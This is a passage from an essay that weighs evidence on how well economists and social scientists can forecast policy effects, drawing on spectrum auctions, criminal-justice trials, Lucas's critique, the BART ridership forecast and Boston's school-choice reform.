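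The European sales of third-generation mobile licences in 2000 are more instructive, because three governments copied a design that had just worked. Most of the figures below come from *How (Not) to Run Auctions* (Klemperer 2001). Paul Klemperer was the main auction theorist advising the British government, so he is not a neutral judge of the comparison.

| Sale | Existing operators | Licences | Bidders | Result |
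|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, March–April | 4 | 5 | 13 | €39 billion, a record |
| Netherlands, July | 5 | 5 | 6 | Under €3 billion; the government had forecast almost €10 billion |
| Italy, October | 4 | 5 | 6 | Under €14 billion; the government had estimated over €25 billion |
| Switzerland, November–December | 3 | 4 | 4 | €20 per head; analysts had expected €400–600 a week earlier |

Klemperer thinks that open auctions with rising prices often deter weaker companies, which know that a stronger rival can always outbid them. When Britain planned to sell four licences in a market with four existing operators, his team designed a hybrid auction that ended with sealed bids. When a fifth licence became available, one had to go to a newcomer. This gave newcomers a reason to bid, so the team switched to an ordinary auction with rising prices.

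The Dutch copied the auction without the spare licence. Italy had one, but by October everyone knew from the earlier sales which companies were strong, and the weak ones stayed away or joined forces. The Italian government had planned to withdraw a licence if bidders did not outnumber licences. It overlooked that one extra bidder may not provide much competition, and the extra bidder quit within two days.

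Switzerland allowed companies to team up just before the sale, and the number of bidders fell from nine to four in a week. With four licences on offer, the remaining bidders had to pay little more than the minimum price, which the government had set far too low. The government tried to change the rules, but the bidders successfully argued that it had no right to. Enthusiasm for these licences had cooled during the year, but Klemperer estimates that every sale in 2000 should still have raised more than €300 per head.

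Not all of these failures happened because governments ignored experts. Klemperer (2002), in *What Really Matters in Auction Design*, says that many auctions worked very badly, including some that leading academic economists helped design.

### Later American auctions

The FCC has held more than 100 auctions since 1994 and raised over $233 billion, about $81 billion of it in a single sale in 2021, according to *Spectrum Auctions*. The agency had to keep adjusting its rules. Knowledge Problem's *FCC Auction Design* describes a review of the first twelve years by the experimental economists Porter and Smith, who found bidders using tactics the designers had not expected, such as sudden large jumps in price and retaliation against rivals. Auction theory did not solve every design problem, and the FCC learned a good deal by trial and error.

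The incentive auction of 2016–17 was more ambitious, because the FCC had to buy frequencies from television stations before it could sell them to mobile companies. It offered the stations falling prices and the mobile companies rising ones, and the sale could close only if the mobile companies' bids covered the cost. The FCC first tried to clear 126 megahertz of spectrum. The stations wanted far more than the mobile companies would pay, so the FCC cut the target three times and closed at 84 megahertz. The mobile companies bid about $19.8 billion, of which roughly $10 billion went to the stations.

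*Markets and Coordination*, by McAfee and Wilkie, lists the recovery of poorly used television spectrum among market design's successes. But it is strange evidence for prediction, because the auction worked without an accurate forecast of what either side would accept. It could do so because the rules let the FCC find out and adjust.

### Piecemeal engineering

Alexandrova and Northcott argue that an auction model gives designers an incomplete claim, such as "open auctions reduce overpayment under conditions...". The model specifies conditions, but real auctions don't meet them. The models of the time assumed perfectly rational bidders with unlimited budgets, and hardly any covered the sale of more than one item. Nobody could work out how the results would change without those assumptions. The experimenters completed the claim by searching for one combination of rules and software that produced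 the behaviour the FCC wanted. On this view, the success confirms that this combination works but doesn't confirm the models.

They compare the designers to a Formula One team. All the teams know the same physics, and the ones that spend most on testing usually win. A car that wins under one season's regulations may lose under the next, just as a good auction design may fail in another country. Theory is necessary, but they think its only scientific value is in helping the engineers.

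They also point out that New Zealand and the United States had much the same theory available and got very different results. But New Zealand's result is not evidence against that theory, because its auction designers failed to apply the theory they had. Anyone who knows the rules of a second-price auction can see that a lone bidder will pay nothing if there is no minimum price.

### Working somewhere and working here

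The governments that copied Britain assumed that a design that had worked there would work for them. The philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright criticises this kind of inference in *Will This Policy Work for You?* (2012). She separates three claims that people confuse: that a policy works somewhere, that it works in general, and that it will work for us. A good randomised trial can establish the first claim, but a government needs to know whether the third is true.

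Her main example is a nutrition project in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, which combined feeding and health care with lessons for mothers on child nutrition. Malnutrition fell, and World Bank evaluators credited this and other nutrition programmes with half to three-quarters of the fall. Bangladesh then ran a project on the same model. After six years, according to Save the Children, malnutrition was as common in the project's areas as elsewhere, although carers had learned more about looking after children. The usual explanation is that many mothers did not control the family's food, because their husbands did the shopping and their mothers-in-law ran the household.

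Cartwright puts the general problem in an equation. For each person,

*Y* = *a* + *bX* + *W*,

where *Y* is the outcome, *X* is the policy, *a* is a starting level and *W* covers the other causes. The number *b* is how much the policy does for that person, and it depends on what she calls *support factors*, the other things that have to be in place before the policy can act. A trial measures only the average of *b* among the people in it. Suppose lessons add one kilogram to a child's weight if the mother controls the food, and nothing if she doesn't. Where 80% of mothers control the food, a trial will find an average gain of 0.8 kilograms. Where 10% do, the same lessons will add 0.1 kilograms, and the trial was not wrong.

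Predicting that the policy will work here also requires that the same causal principle holds in both places, that the policy is described at the right level of generality, and that nothing breaks the chain between cause and effect. Cartwright doubts that people can assume the first. She found three toasters on sale in Oxford, priced from £41 to £158, and presumed that they had different insides even though people had built them for the same job. Two societies are even less likely to work in the same way.

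### The predictions inside the engineering

One could object that engineers also make predictions. They rely on mechanics and chemistry to build a racing car, and testing may separate the winners from the losers only because every team already knows the physics. Alexandrova and Northcott can answer that physics has plenty of support from outside motor racing, whereas the support for auction theory is in dispute. Settling this requires forecasts that people made from theory, before the event, about places where nobody had tested the design.

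The Dutch auction is one example. Klemperer and another economist, Emiel Maasland, predicted that very few newcomers would enter a rising auction with as many existing operators as licences, and the Dutch press quoted Klemperer before the sale. Only one newcomer competed, and it was weak. The forecast needed no advanced mathematics. Klemperer says that good auction design is mostly "good undergraduate industrial organisation", meaning the basic economics of how firms compete. The two economists also did what Cartwright asks for by naming a support factor, the spare licence, and checking whether the Netherlands had it. Cartwright thinks we can do better than simple copying, often with knowledge we already have.

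The claim that nothing transfers is too strong. Britain's design did not work in the Netherlands, but the reasoning behind it still applied there and showed in advance why the design would fail. The laboratory work also relied on transfer, because Plott's team had to assume that telephone companies would behave enough like Caltech students. The matching schemes for doctors offer some support too. But Klemperer's forecast is a single success that he reported himself, and he concedes that nobody could have predicted exactly how the Italian sale would go wrong. He also forecast the direction of the outcome, not its size. The official revenue forecasts were too low by billions of dollars in America and too high by billions of euros in the Netherlands and Italy.

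The British team had advantages that few reformers of a whole society will have. It started planning in 1997 for a sale in 2000, tested designs on bidders in a laboratory, and kept the right to cancel if too few companies took part. Cartwright cites an old argument of the Chicago School of economics, that when a government acts on a regularity in people's behaviour, it may change the habits and preferences that produced the regularity. Someone who proposes to replace a country's pension system has to take this danger into account, but the auction's designers could mostly ignore it because the sale left most of British life as it was.

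## The view that large social programmes are the right comparison

People who think auctions are the wrong comparison would judge a plan to reduce crime, get people into work or improve schools by how similar attempts turned out. The economist Friedrich Hayek gave a theoretical reason to expect disappointing results, and evaluators of social programmes have counted how often they occur.

### Patterns and particular outcomes

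In his Nobel prize lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge* (1974), Hayek blamed accelerating inflation on policies that most economists had recommended. He traced the failure to economists' habit of imitating physics. Physicists can usually measure whatever determines an outcome, but the outcome in a market depends partly on what each buyer and seller knows about their own circumstances, and nobody can collect all of that.

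Averages work for a gas, where one molecule is much like another, but they don't solve the problem for societies. Hayek thought societies show *organised complexity*, meaning that the result also depends on how the individual parts are connected. He compared the economist to someone watching a ball game between evenly matched players. A spectator who knows the rules can soon tell which game it is and what kinds of move to expect, but to predict the result they would need to know the state of every player's attention, heart and lungs at each moment.

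Economists can therefore make what Hayek called *pattern predictions*, which describe the general features of an outcome. Evidence can still refute these predictions. Hayek believed that unemployment arises when wages and prices are out of line with demand, and he accepted that he would be wrong if a general rise in wages caused no unemployment while the money supply stayed constant. But he said economists could never use his theory to work out the particular wages at which everyone would find work. In policy, he wanted governments to act like gardeners, who provide good conditions for growth, rather than like craftsmen, who shape every detail.

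This fits the redesign of the residency match, where theory gave the direction of the effect but not its size. It also does not rule out Hanson's forecast of falling wages, which is a pattern prediction.

The weakness in Hayek's argument is that pattern predictions are hard to check. He rejected the theory of unemployment with the most statistical support in favour of his own, although he conceded that nobody could measure how far actual wages were from the right ones. He also didn't count successes and failures, so his argument can't supply a base rate.

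### The iron law

The sociologist Peter Rossi was a leading American evaluator of social programmes from the 1960s to the 1980s. In *The Iron Law Of Evaluation And Other Metallic Rules* (1987), he summed up two decades of evaluations in the rule that the best first guess about any large social programme is that it will have no net effect, meaning that outcomes will be the same as they would have been without it. Job retraining had not been shown to raise earnings. Most attempts to rehabilitate prisoners had not reduced reoffending, and most new teaching methods had done little better than the old ones.

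Rossi added that the better the evaluation, the more likely it is to show no effect. People who sign up for a programme are often those who would have improved without it, so comparing them with people who didn't sign up can make the programme look more effective than it is. Assigning places at random removes this bias.

Rossi also admitted many exceptions. Old-age pensions and Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, had greatly improved their lives. Medicaid, the equivalent for poor people, had given them much better access to doctors, and federally funded family planning clinics had reduced births. The law is therefore false if taken literally, because if most programmes do nothing, some help and only a few do harm, the average effect is probably above zero. Rossi called his laws "slightly overdrawn" and defended them only as statistical tendencies.

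The biggest successes on his list provide money or pay for a service, while most of the failures tried to change people. Rossi thought government agencies could calculate and send out cheques very reliably, but doubted that they could tailor help to individuals on a large scale. He also pointed out that nobody had rigorously evaluated pensions, because everyone assumed they worked. Evaluators mostly study programmes that somebody doubts, so a base rate of success taken from evaluations is probably too low for social programmes in general.

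Rossi blamed many of the failures on legislators and officials, whom he called amateurs. The Kennedy administration, for example, apparently created Community Mental Health Centers without consulting the agency that would have to run them. Social scientists made mistakes too. In one experiment, researchers offered poor households a rent subsidy if they moved to better housing, but few moved. The researchers had overlooked the cost of moving, and their housing standards ruled out homes that the tenants found acceptable. Rossi thought basic research in sociology, psychology and anthropology had neglected the things that governments can change, but he exempted economics and political science.

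### Fifty years of trials in criminal justice

Megan Stevenson, an economist who studies criminal justice, offers more recent evidence in *Cause, Effect, and the Structure of the Social World* (2023). She starts from a 2006 survey by two criminologists. It covered every randomised trial they could find from the previous fifty years that had at least 100 participants, measured offending and was written up in English. The 122 trials tested programmes such as therapy, job training, boot camps and drug testing. In 29 of them (24%), the researchers found a *statistically significant* benefit, meaning one that chance alone would rarely produce. In 77 (63%), the result was at least in the desired direction, which Stevenson calls better than a coin flip, "but not much".

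The counts are somewhat better than that sounds. If none of the programmes had any effect, luck would have produced about three significant benefits, but there were 29. A trial can also miss a real benefit. Its *power* is the chance that it will detect a benefit of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%, and Stevenson concedes that some of these trials probably fell short. The table gives the share of programmes that would have to work to produce 29 significant benefits, assuming that every trial had the same power and no programme did harm.

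| Power of each trial | Share of programmes that worked | Trials expected to point the right way |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 28% | 78 |
| 40% | 57% | 93 |

The actual number in the right direction was 77, which fits the first row much better. The calculation is rough, because some programmes did harm and because researchers often leave disappointing results unpublished, which makes the published record look too good. Even so, it suggests that perhaps a quarter of these programmes, and probably not half, had a sizeable benefit.

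Most early successes that other researchers tried to repeat did not hold up. In a Minneapolis trial of police responses to domestic violence calls, arresting suspects was followed by fewer repeat incidents over the next six months than sending them away or giving advice. Rossi had listed this trial among his exceptions. Many places adopted mandatory arrest, but only one of six further trials found a significant benefit.

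Hawaii's Project HOPE gave people on probation a short, immediate jail stay for each violation. It appealed to economists because people tend to respond more to prompt penalties than to distant ones. After a trial found large falls in drug use and time in jail, officials copied the programme in about 160 places. Trials at five sites then found no detectable improvement. Some people credited the first result to an unusually gifted judge. However, a later trial in Hawaii with the same judge found fewer failed drug tests but no reduction in days in jail.

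City summer jobs for teenagers have done better. In trials in several cities, the jobs reduced teenagers' involvement with the criminal justice system, although they did not raise average earnings later.

Stevenson concludes that *cascades*, in which a small intervention sets off large and lasting changes, are rare. In a cascade, a temporary job might help a released prisoner find a flat, stay off drugs and settle down. More often, whatever made work hard to find before the programme is still there when it ends. She calls such forces *stabilisers*, and admits that the two terms restate her findings without explaining them. Like Cartwright, she thinks that causes depend heavily on context.

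The magazine Vital City published a set of replies in 2024. One of them, *The Case for Optimism*, criticises Stevenson for relying almost entirely on the 2006 survey, and cites newsletters listing dozens of newer trials with good results. That criticism is overstated, since she also discusses later trials of HOPE, summer jobs and police body cameras. A list of successes also can't show how often trials succeed, because it leaves out the failures.

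Anna Harvey argued, according to Vital City's *Editors' Note*, that researchers have found benefits with other methods, such as comparing places that happened to adopt a policy at different times. These studies add to the evidence, but their methods may overstate a programme's benefits. Stevenson cites a review of extra policing in high-crime spots in which the average effect was 0.11 standard deviations in randomised trials and 0.17 in studies without random assignment.

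### Manzi's argument

Jim Manzi, who founded a company that sells software for business experiments, argued more broadly in City Journal in 2010 that the social sciences had not produced a substantial body of "useful, nonobvious, and reliable predictive rules" about human behaviour. His main example is the American stimulus bill of 2009, which proposed about $800 billion in government borrowing and spending. Nobel laureates in economics disagreed about the bill, and the outcome could not show who was right, because an economist who had predicted 8% unemployment with the bill and 10% without it could respond to an actual figure of 10% by saying that it would have been 12% without the bill.

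Manzi attributes the problem to *causal density*, the number and complexity of the causes at work. He thinks only controlled experiments can handle it, and has little faith in statistical models fitted to past data. A review of the models published in a leading criminology journal between 1968 and 2005 found that they left 80 to 90% of the variation in crime unexplained, and that newer models did no better than older ones.

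This is good evidence against unconditional forecasts of crime, but much weaker evidence against conditional ones. A model can fail to explain most of the differences in crime between cities and still estimate correctly what hiring more police would do. We need other evidence to tell whether such estimates are correct.

The experimental results that Manzi reports don't add much to Stevenson's, because they come from the same 122 trials. Manzi sorted the 103 American trials into 40 types of programme, 22 of which had more than one trial. Of those 22, only encouraging the owners of run-down properties to clean them up worked every time, and it had just two trials. Working every time is a very demanding standard, because a programme that works will pass three tests with 80% power only about half the time.

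The word "nonobvious" also excludes some of what economists predict best. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, researchers ran large trials of a guaranteed income for poor Americans. They expected recipients to work less, and Stevenson reports that this happened in every trial. Because the direction was easy to predict, the trials were mainly meant to measure the size of the effect. Manzi himself says that in the welfare trials of the 1990s, adding a work requirement got people into jobs when other ideas had failed. He concludes that changing incentives works more often than trying to change people. This is close to Rossi's view, and it is more encouraging for economics than for social science as a whole.

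### Effects that small trials miss

In *The Hubris of Social Scientists*, published in Vital City, Sherry Glied accepts Stevenson's main finding but blames researchers for expecting too much. Most new ideas fail in medicine too. Fewer than 2% of the drugs that academics investigate before human trials reach the market. Social problems are also very old, and Glied thinks earlier generations have already adopted most of the remedies that work well. If so, new programmes will have modest effects at best, and these are hard to detect.

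Suppose 30% of released prisoners reoffend within a year, and a programme cuts this to 27%. A trial would need about 7,000 people for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. A trial with 100 people, the minimum for the 2006 survey, would detect it about one time in twenty. A city might still be very glad of this 10% fall in reoffending. Aaron Chalfin, whose reply appears in Conversable Economist's *Pushback on Pessimism about Randomized Controlled Trials* (2024), asks why anyone should dismiss an improvement of 5% or 10% because it isn't a transformation.

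Health insurance is the best example of a programme with an effect that researchers missed until they had enough data. When Oregon allocated public insurance by lottery, the winners used more health care and had fewer bills sent to debt collectors, but researchers found no statistically significant effect on their physical health. Stevenson counts this result among the disappointments.

Wyse and Meyer, in *Saved by Medicaid*, used records on 37 million low-income adults to compare states that expanded Medicaid at different times or not at all. They found that expansion raised enrolment by 12 percentage points and cut deaths among low-income adults by 2.5%. Since only about one person in eight gained cover, this implies that enrolling cut a person's risk of death by about 21%. UChicago News reports that expansion saved about 27,400 lives between 2010 and 2022. States chose whether to expand,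 so this was not a randomised trial, but Wyse and Meyer committed to an analysis plan in advance, which left them less room to pick a result they liked.

A small trial that finds no effect is therefore weak evidence that a programme has none. The programme may have a small benefit that a bigger study would detect, but, as Stevenson points out, the small trial can't rule out a small harm either.

### Failed programmes and failed forecasts

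A disappointing programme counts against social scientists' ability to predict only if some of them predicted that it would work. The hopes of Rossi's legislators are little evidence of what a sociologist would have forecast. Researchers may also run a trial because they don't know what it will show. The economist Jennifer Doleac argues in Davis Vanguard's *Jennifer Doleac Says Criminal Justice Reform Must Follow Evidence, Not Assumptions* (2026) that governments should test many ideas and expect most to fail. Someone who followed that advice and predicted "no significant benefit" for all 122 crime trials would have been correct for about three-quarters of them.

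HOPE is closer to a failed forecast, because its supporters expected success elsewhere on the basis of a theory. The Chicago economist George Stigler described similar cases within economics in a 1964 talk, which Chicago Booth Review reprinted as *The Danger of Making Policy Based on Assumption*. American states had been regulating electricity prices for about half a century, and experts were confident that this kept prices down. Stigler and Claire Friedland did the first reasonably broad study and found no detectable effect.

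Stigler also examined the Securities and Exchange Commission, which Congress created in the 1930s to protect investors. He compared new shares issued in 1923–28 with those issued in 1948–55, measuring each group against established shares. He found no important difference, and buyers in both periods lost about a fifth of their money in the first year. A comparison across the Depression and a world war could easily miss a modest benefit, but Stigler was right to complain that nobody had checked in thirty years whether the commission helped investors.

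Negative results can also be useful. A programme called Scared Straight took teenagers into adult prisons to frighten them away from crime, and trials showed that it made them more likely to offend. *The Case for Optimism* credits this research with helping to end the programme.

### Reforms that nobody can test first

Nearly all this evidence comes from programmes that changed one thing in some people's lives and left everything else alone, as a randomised trial requires. Stevenson therefore makes no claim about technological revolutions or reforms such as abolishing prisons, where a government would have to change much of society at once. She thinks anyone who wants large change may have to attempt reform of that kind "half-blind". Some of her readers took the article as support for Hayek and others for Marx, and she doubts that trials can decide between them.

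Philip Cook and Jens Ludwig argue in Vital City's *Incrementalism Beats YOLO* that reform need not be sweeping to achieve a lot. They point out that American states raised the school-leaving age step by step during the twentieth century, and that each extra year of school increased earnings by 10 to 14%. Mexico tested payments to mothers whose children attended school and had health checks, then extended them to the whole country, and more than 50 other countries followed. Cook and Ludwig also warn about untested reforms, citing the collectivisation of farms in Russia and the high-rise public housing that the US government spent billions to build and later billions to demolish.

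These examples are selective, and someone with the opposite view could cite old-age pensions, which Rossi considered America's most successful social programme. The iron law can't settle the disagreement, because it is based mostly on services that tried to change individuals. It gives good reason to doubt the next rehabilitation scheme, but very little basis for predicting whether an untried change to a whole society will turn out more like pensions or collective farms.

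## Predictions made before a reform and checked afterwards

Nobody ran a trial of old-age pensions or collective farms before introducing them, so knowing their effects in advance required a forecast. The best evidence on whether economists can forecast such effects comes from reforms where they wrote down a prediction beforehand and somebody later compared it with the outcome. Such comparisons are rare. *How Well Do Structural Demand Models Work?* (Pathak and Shi, 2018) quotes the economists Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke's complaint that people who forecast by simulation seem to "favor it as a matter of principle" without showing that the simulations are accurate.

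Even an honest researcher who already knows the outcome may lean towards assumptions that give the right answer. That is why it matters to publish the forecast first, and why Wyse and Meyer committed to their analysis plan in advance.

### How a structural model forecasts an untried policy

A *structural model* describes how people choose. Economists estimate it from choices people have already made and use it to simulate a policy nobody has tried. A city planning its first bus lane has no data on bus lanes, but it can find out how its commuters trade time against money and use that to predict what they would do if the bus were faster.

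Daniel McFadden, who shared the 2000 Nobel prize in economics, developed the standard model for choices between separate options, such as a car and a bus. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), the model splits the value of each option to a person into a part that the analyst can estimate from observed facts and a part that the analyst can't see. People simply pick the option they value most. The model deals in probabilities only because the analyst lacks information. Under a convenient assumption about the unseen part, the chance that someone takes the bus is

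*P*(bus) = exp(*V*bus) / [exp(*V*car) + exp(*V*bus)],

where *V* is the observed part of the value. Economists call this the *logit* formula.

Suppose we estimate from past choices that each minute of travel lowers *V* by 0.05 and each pound of cost lowers it by 0.4. The car takes 30 minutes and costs £5, so its *V* is −3.5. The bus takes 50 minutes and costs £2, so its *V* is −3.3. The formula therefore predicts that 55% of commuters will take the bus. If a bus lane cut the bus journey to 40 minutes, the bus's *V* would rise to −2.8 and its share to 67%. This conditional forecast can be made even if the city has never had a bus lane.

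The formula has a known weakness when the policy adds a new option. Suppose the city instead builds a tram that is as slow and cheap as the original bus. The formula gives the tram and the bus 35.5% each and the car 29%, so public transport's share rises from 55% to 71%. But if commuters see the tram as another bus, it should take nearly all its passengers from the bus and leave the car's share at about 45%.

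### Lucas's warning

The economist Robert Lucas made a more general objection in 1976. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, he attacked the large statistical models that governments were using to compare economic policies. These models consisted of equations fitted to past data, such as one linking household spending to income. To evaluate a policy, economists changed the tax rate or the money supply in the model and left the equations alone. Lucas objected that the equations describe people's decisions, which depend partly on what they expect the government to do. If the policy changes, their expectations and decisions will change too, and the old equations will no longer hold.

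He started with household spending. In the theory he used, a household spends a fixed share *k* of its long-run income and largely ignores temporary ups and downs. An economist who fits a line to data on income and spending will find that an extra pound of income goes with extra spending of

*k* × (variance of long-run income) / (variance of long-run income + variance of temporary income).

Suppose *k*, the share of long-run income that households spend, is 0.9, and long-run differences make up two-thirds of the variance in income. An economist will then find that people spend 60p of each extra pound. That figure describes the data correctly but would be wrong for a tax cut, because households would spend about 90p of each pound from a cut they believed to be permanent and very little of a one-off rebate.

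Lucas praised the models' short-term forecasting record, but argued that it came from practices such as refitting the equations often and adjusting them when recent errors all ran in one direction. These practices keep a forecast for the next few months accurate even if the equations are slowly changing, but they don't help an economist predict what a new policy would do over ten years. Even a perfect record of forecasting recessions would therefore not have shown that economists could evaluate policies.

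The models he criticised implied that a country could keep unemployment permanently lower by accepting permanently higher inflation. Economists still disagree about how much his warning matters in practice. Vansteenberghe (2026), in *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule*, reports that one study of monetary policy models found the problem was of modest importance, while another argued that the usual test can't detect it in small samples. Models built around people's expectations ought to cope better with a change in policy, but a third study found that some of them may be less stable than older models that leave expectations out.

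How well past data predict a policy's effects probably depends on the size of the change. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) cites an argument that the public may take a long time to notice a modest change in policy, so relations estimated from past data should hold for a while. If that is right, the warning against relying on such relations applies most strongly to the large reforms for which governments most need forecasts.

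Economists build structural models partly to answer Lucas's critique. They try to estimate people's underlying preferences, hoping these will stay the same when the policy changes.

### The BART forecast

In the early 1970s, transport planners mostly used *gravity models*, which assume, by analogy with gravity, that the number of trips between two districts rises with their size and falls with the travel time between them. McFadden thought these models were too coarse to predict the use of a new kind of transport. The Bay Area Rapid Transit railway (BART) was then under construction around San Francisco, so he chose it as a test. His team surveyed commuters before the trains ran, modelled how they chose to get to work, and interviewed them again in 1975.

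McFadden reports in the transport magazine Access that the official forecast was for BART to carry about 15% of trips to work. His team forecast 6.3%, and the actual share was 6.2%. BART's own forecast of total ridership in 1975 was 258,500 riders a day, but the actual number was 131,400, according to Access.

An early technical account of the test is less favorable to structural forecasting than the famous match between 6.3% and 6.2%. Train (1977), in *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test*, took a logit model estimated on 771 workers before BART opened and applied it to a sample of workers afterwards.

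| Way of getting to work | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 53.2% | 59.5% |
| Sharing a car | 21.0% | 21.6% |
| Bus | 13.6% | 12.1% |
| BART, reaching the station on foot | 7.5% | 0.6% |
| BART, reaching the station by bus or car | 4.8% | 6.1% |

The model predicted a total BART share of 12.3%, but the actual share in this sample was 6.8%. Train then removed the four people who had walked to BART, took that option out of the model and recalculated the shares. BART's predicted share became 6.3% and its actual share 6.2%. The Access article gives the same figures as this second calculation for every way of travelling. The famous match between prediction and outcome therefore leaves out walking to BART, the option the model got most wrong, and nobody could have known to leave it out until the trains were running. With that option included, the model did only a little better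 than the official forecast of 15%.

Train looked for the cause of the error. The model's weakness with new options explained at most part of it, because two models without that weakness still overpredicted public transport use by 35% and 22%, compared with 37% for the original. Walking to BART seems to have had some drawback that walking to a bus stop didn't, and the model didn't cover it. The data on walking times were also wrong, because the researchers had adapted a simulated 1980 bus network by deleting the planned extra routes without lengthening the walks to the remaining stops.

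McFadden admits that his team was partly "right for the wrong reasons", because it overestimated how far people would walk and how many would still take the bus. He has also said the team was lucky to come so close, given the margin of error. BART is good evidence that a model of individual choices can do better than an official forecast that contained what he calls "a dollop of BART boosterism", but weak evidence that such a model can predict the size of an effect to within a few per cent.

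### Boston's new school choice plan

The Boston study is a much better test. Boston had for years used three zones for elementary school admission. Families ranked the schools in their zone, and a version of the deferred acceptance algorithm assigned the places. In 2012 the mayor wanted children to go to school closer to home, and officials proposed several new maps. The city asked Parag Pathak and Peng Shi to predict what families would do under each plan, and delayed its decision until they reported.

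The city adopted a plan that gave each family its own list of schools. The list included every school within a mile and the nearest few from the upper tiers of the city's school quality ratings, which are based on test scores. A typical applicant for Kindergarten 1 (K1), which is optional, kept nine of their previous options, lost sixteen and gained about three. The changes were similar for Kindergarten 2 (K2), when schooling becomes compulsory.

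Families had to submit their rankings by January 31, 2014. That month, before the rankings were available, the two researchers published their forecasts and their plan for checking them, in Pathak and Shi (2014), *Demand Modeling, Forecasting, and Counterfactuals, Part I*. For each grade in 14 neighbourhoods, they predicted

- the chance that a child who wanted a place at a school in the top two tiers would get one;
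- the average walking distance to the assigned school;
- the number of children left without a place after the first round.

Their logit model estimated how much families valued a short walk, a sibling at the school, high test scores and other features. To make a forecast, they simulated a set of applicants, used the model to simulate each family's ranking of schools, and ran the assignment algorithm. They did this 1,000 times and averaged the results. A logit model that allowed families' tastes to differ more gave almost the same results.

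The researchers compared the logit model with a rule of thumb that needed no estimation. The rule assumed that children already at a school would want to stay, younger siblings would follow older ones, and children learning English would choose language programmes. Everyone else would pick the highest tier available and, within it, the nearest school. The logit model was mostly better when both methods were tested on the year before the reform, so the researchers predicted that it would be more accurate in both grades.

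It did best only in K1. The table gives the overall error across the 14 neighbourhoods, first for the original forecasts and then for forecasts that use data on the children who actually applied.

| | K1: logit | K1: rule of thumb | K2: logit | K2: rule of thumb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original forecast** | | | | |
| Chance of a place at a top-tier school (percentage points) | 13 | 26 | 15 | 13 |
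| Walking distance (miles) | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Children without a place | 22 | 30 | 41 | 34 |
| **With the actual applicants** | | | | |
| Chance of a place at a top-tier school (percentage points) | 5 | 22 | 12 | 22 |
| Walking distance (miles) | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Children without a place | 7 | 8 | 14 | 15 |

In K2, the rule of thumb did slightly better than the logit model on two of the three measures. Pathak and Shi attribute this to luck, because the rule's errors about what families wanted offset errors in forecasting who would apply. When they used the actual applicants instead of the forecast, the logit model did better on every measure in both grades, though only slightly on the number of children without a place.

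The researchers also gave their original forecasts ranges that were too narrow. Each range should have contained the outcome 95% of the time, but for the number of K2 children without a place, it did so in only 14% of neighbourhoods.

#### What stayed the same

The choice model passed the test that Lucas's warning suggests, because families' preferences were stable enough that a forecaster could use estimates from the old system to predict choices under the new one. The reform gave families very different lists of schools, and a new website showed them each school's tier, which might have changed what they wanted. Yet re-estimating the model from choices made after the reform hardly improved its predictions.

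The model was much better at predicting groups than individuals. It named the wrong first choice for 54% of K1 applicants, which is poor, although random guessing would have been wrong for 93%. It predicted more accurately what share of families in each neighbourhood would choose each school, with about half the error of the rule of thumb. This supports Hanson's claim that free choices can be predictable in aggregate.

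#### Who applied

Most of the forecast's error came from predicting who would apply, which involved very little economics. The researchers based this prediction on averages and trends from the previous four years. They expected 1,482 children already in the system to apply for K2, with a standard error of 30, but 2,051 applied. They expected 2,196 new K2 applicants and got 1,875. They also expected 31% of K2 applicants to qualify for English-language programmes, but only 15% did.

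These errors had separate causes. The researchers had misunderstood how the school system recorded children who moved up a grade. The number of new applicants, which had been rising, fell. Another office of the school system had changed the language test that determined who qualified, and the officials working with the researchers did not know about the change.

Errors in outside inputs, such as the number of applicants in a school lottery, matter more for forecasts of a system-wide effect than for forecasts of the effect on one family. The number of applicants doesn't change which school a family is predicted to rank first, but it does change their child's predicted chance of a place, because families compete for the same seats. A mistake about that number can therefore make the forecast wrong even for children whose own choices the model predicted correctly. Wages, rents and hospital waiting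 lists similarly depend on how many people need jobs, homes and treatment, and a reform of a whole society has many more outside inputs than a school lottery.

It is also unclear whether the new plan caused the fall in new applicants. Boston may have had fewer children of that age, or more families may have chosen charter schools, private schools or the suburbs, and the researchers did not have the data to tell these explanations apart. If the plan drove families away, the fall was part of its effect, and the model could not predict it because it took participation as given.

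Boston had to choose a plan without knowing who would apply, although the test with the actual applicants is arguably the fair one for a conditional forecast, which is only meant to predict what difference the policy makes. The researchers therefore checked how often a forecast would have ranked two of the eight plans in the wrong order. Nobody could observe the seven plans that Boston rejected, so they used the model with the later choices and the actual applicants as the standard.

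| Forecast | Comparisons in the wrong order |
|---|---|
| Logit model with the actual applicants | 5% |
| Logit model with the applicants from the year before | 16% |
| Rule of thumb with the applicants from the year before | 32% |
| Random guess | 50% |

The errors about applicants were large enough that Boston might have picked another plan without them. Still, the model got most comparisons right, and a city choosing between plans needs the correct ranking more than exact numbers. The standard is itself a logit model, so it somewhat favours the logit model.

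Boston was also an easy case to predict, because the researchers had every family's full ranking and exact location, families had no reason to rank schools untruthfully, and the reform changed little except the lists.

Other tests give mixed results. Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin estimated a model on Mexican families who were not receiving the school payments, and its predictions matched the effects measured in a randomised trial. Scott Carrell and colleagues used earlier estimates of how students influence one another to design new groups that would raise achievement, but the estimates predicted the results poorly.

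### Tradable permits, electricity and road charges

Some larger reforms also had forecasts on record, from governments as well as economists.

| Reform | Direction | Size | What forecasters missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US sulphur dioxide trading, from 1995 | Right: emissions and costs fell | Permits were much cheaper than most forecasts | Cheap low-sulphur coal; the scale of the health benefits |
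| California's electricity market, 2000–01 | Officials wrong, some economists right | Far worse than officials had allowed for | Several shocks at once, with retail prices frozen |
| Stockholm's congestion charge, 2006 | Right | Roughly right for traffic | How much queues would shrink |
| New York's congestion charge, 2025 | Right | About 13% fewer vehicles forecast, about 11% in the first year | Months of political delay |

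The American programme capped the sulphur dioxide that power stations could emit and let them trade permits. Economists had long argued that trading would cut pollution more cheaply than making every plant meet the same standard, because plants that could reduce emissions cheaply would make more of the cuts. Before the programme began, most forecasts put the price of a permit at several hundred dollars a ton. In early 1996 permits sold for less than $100.

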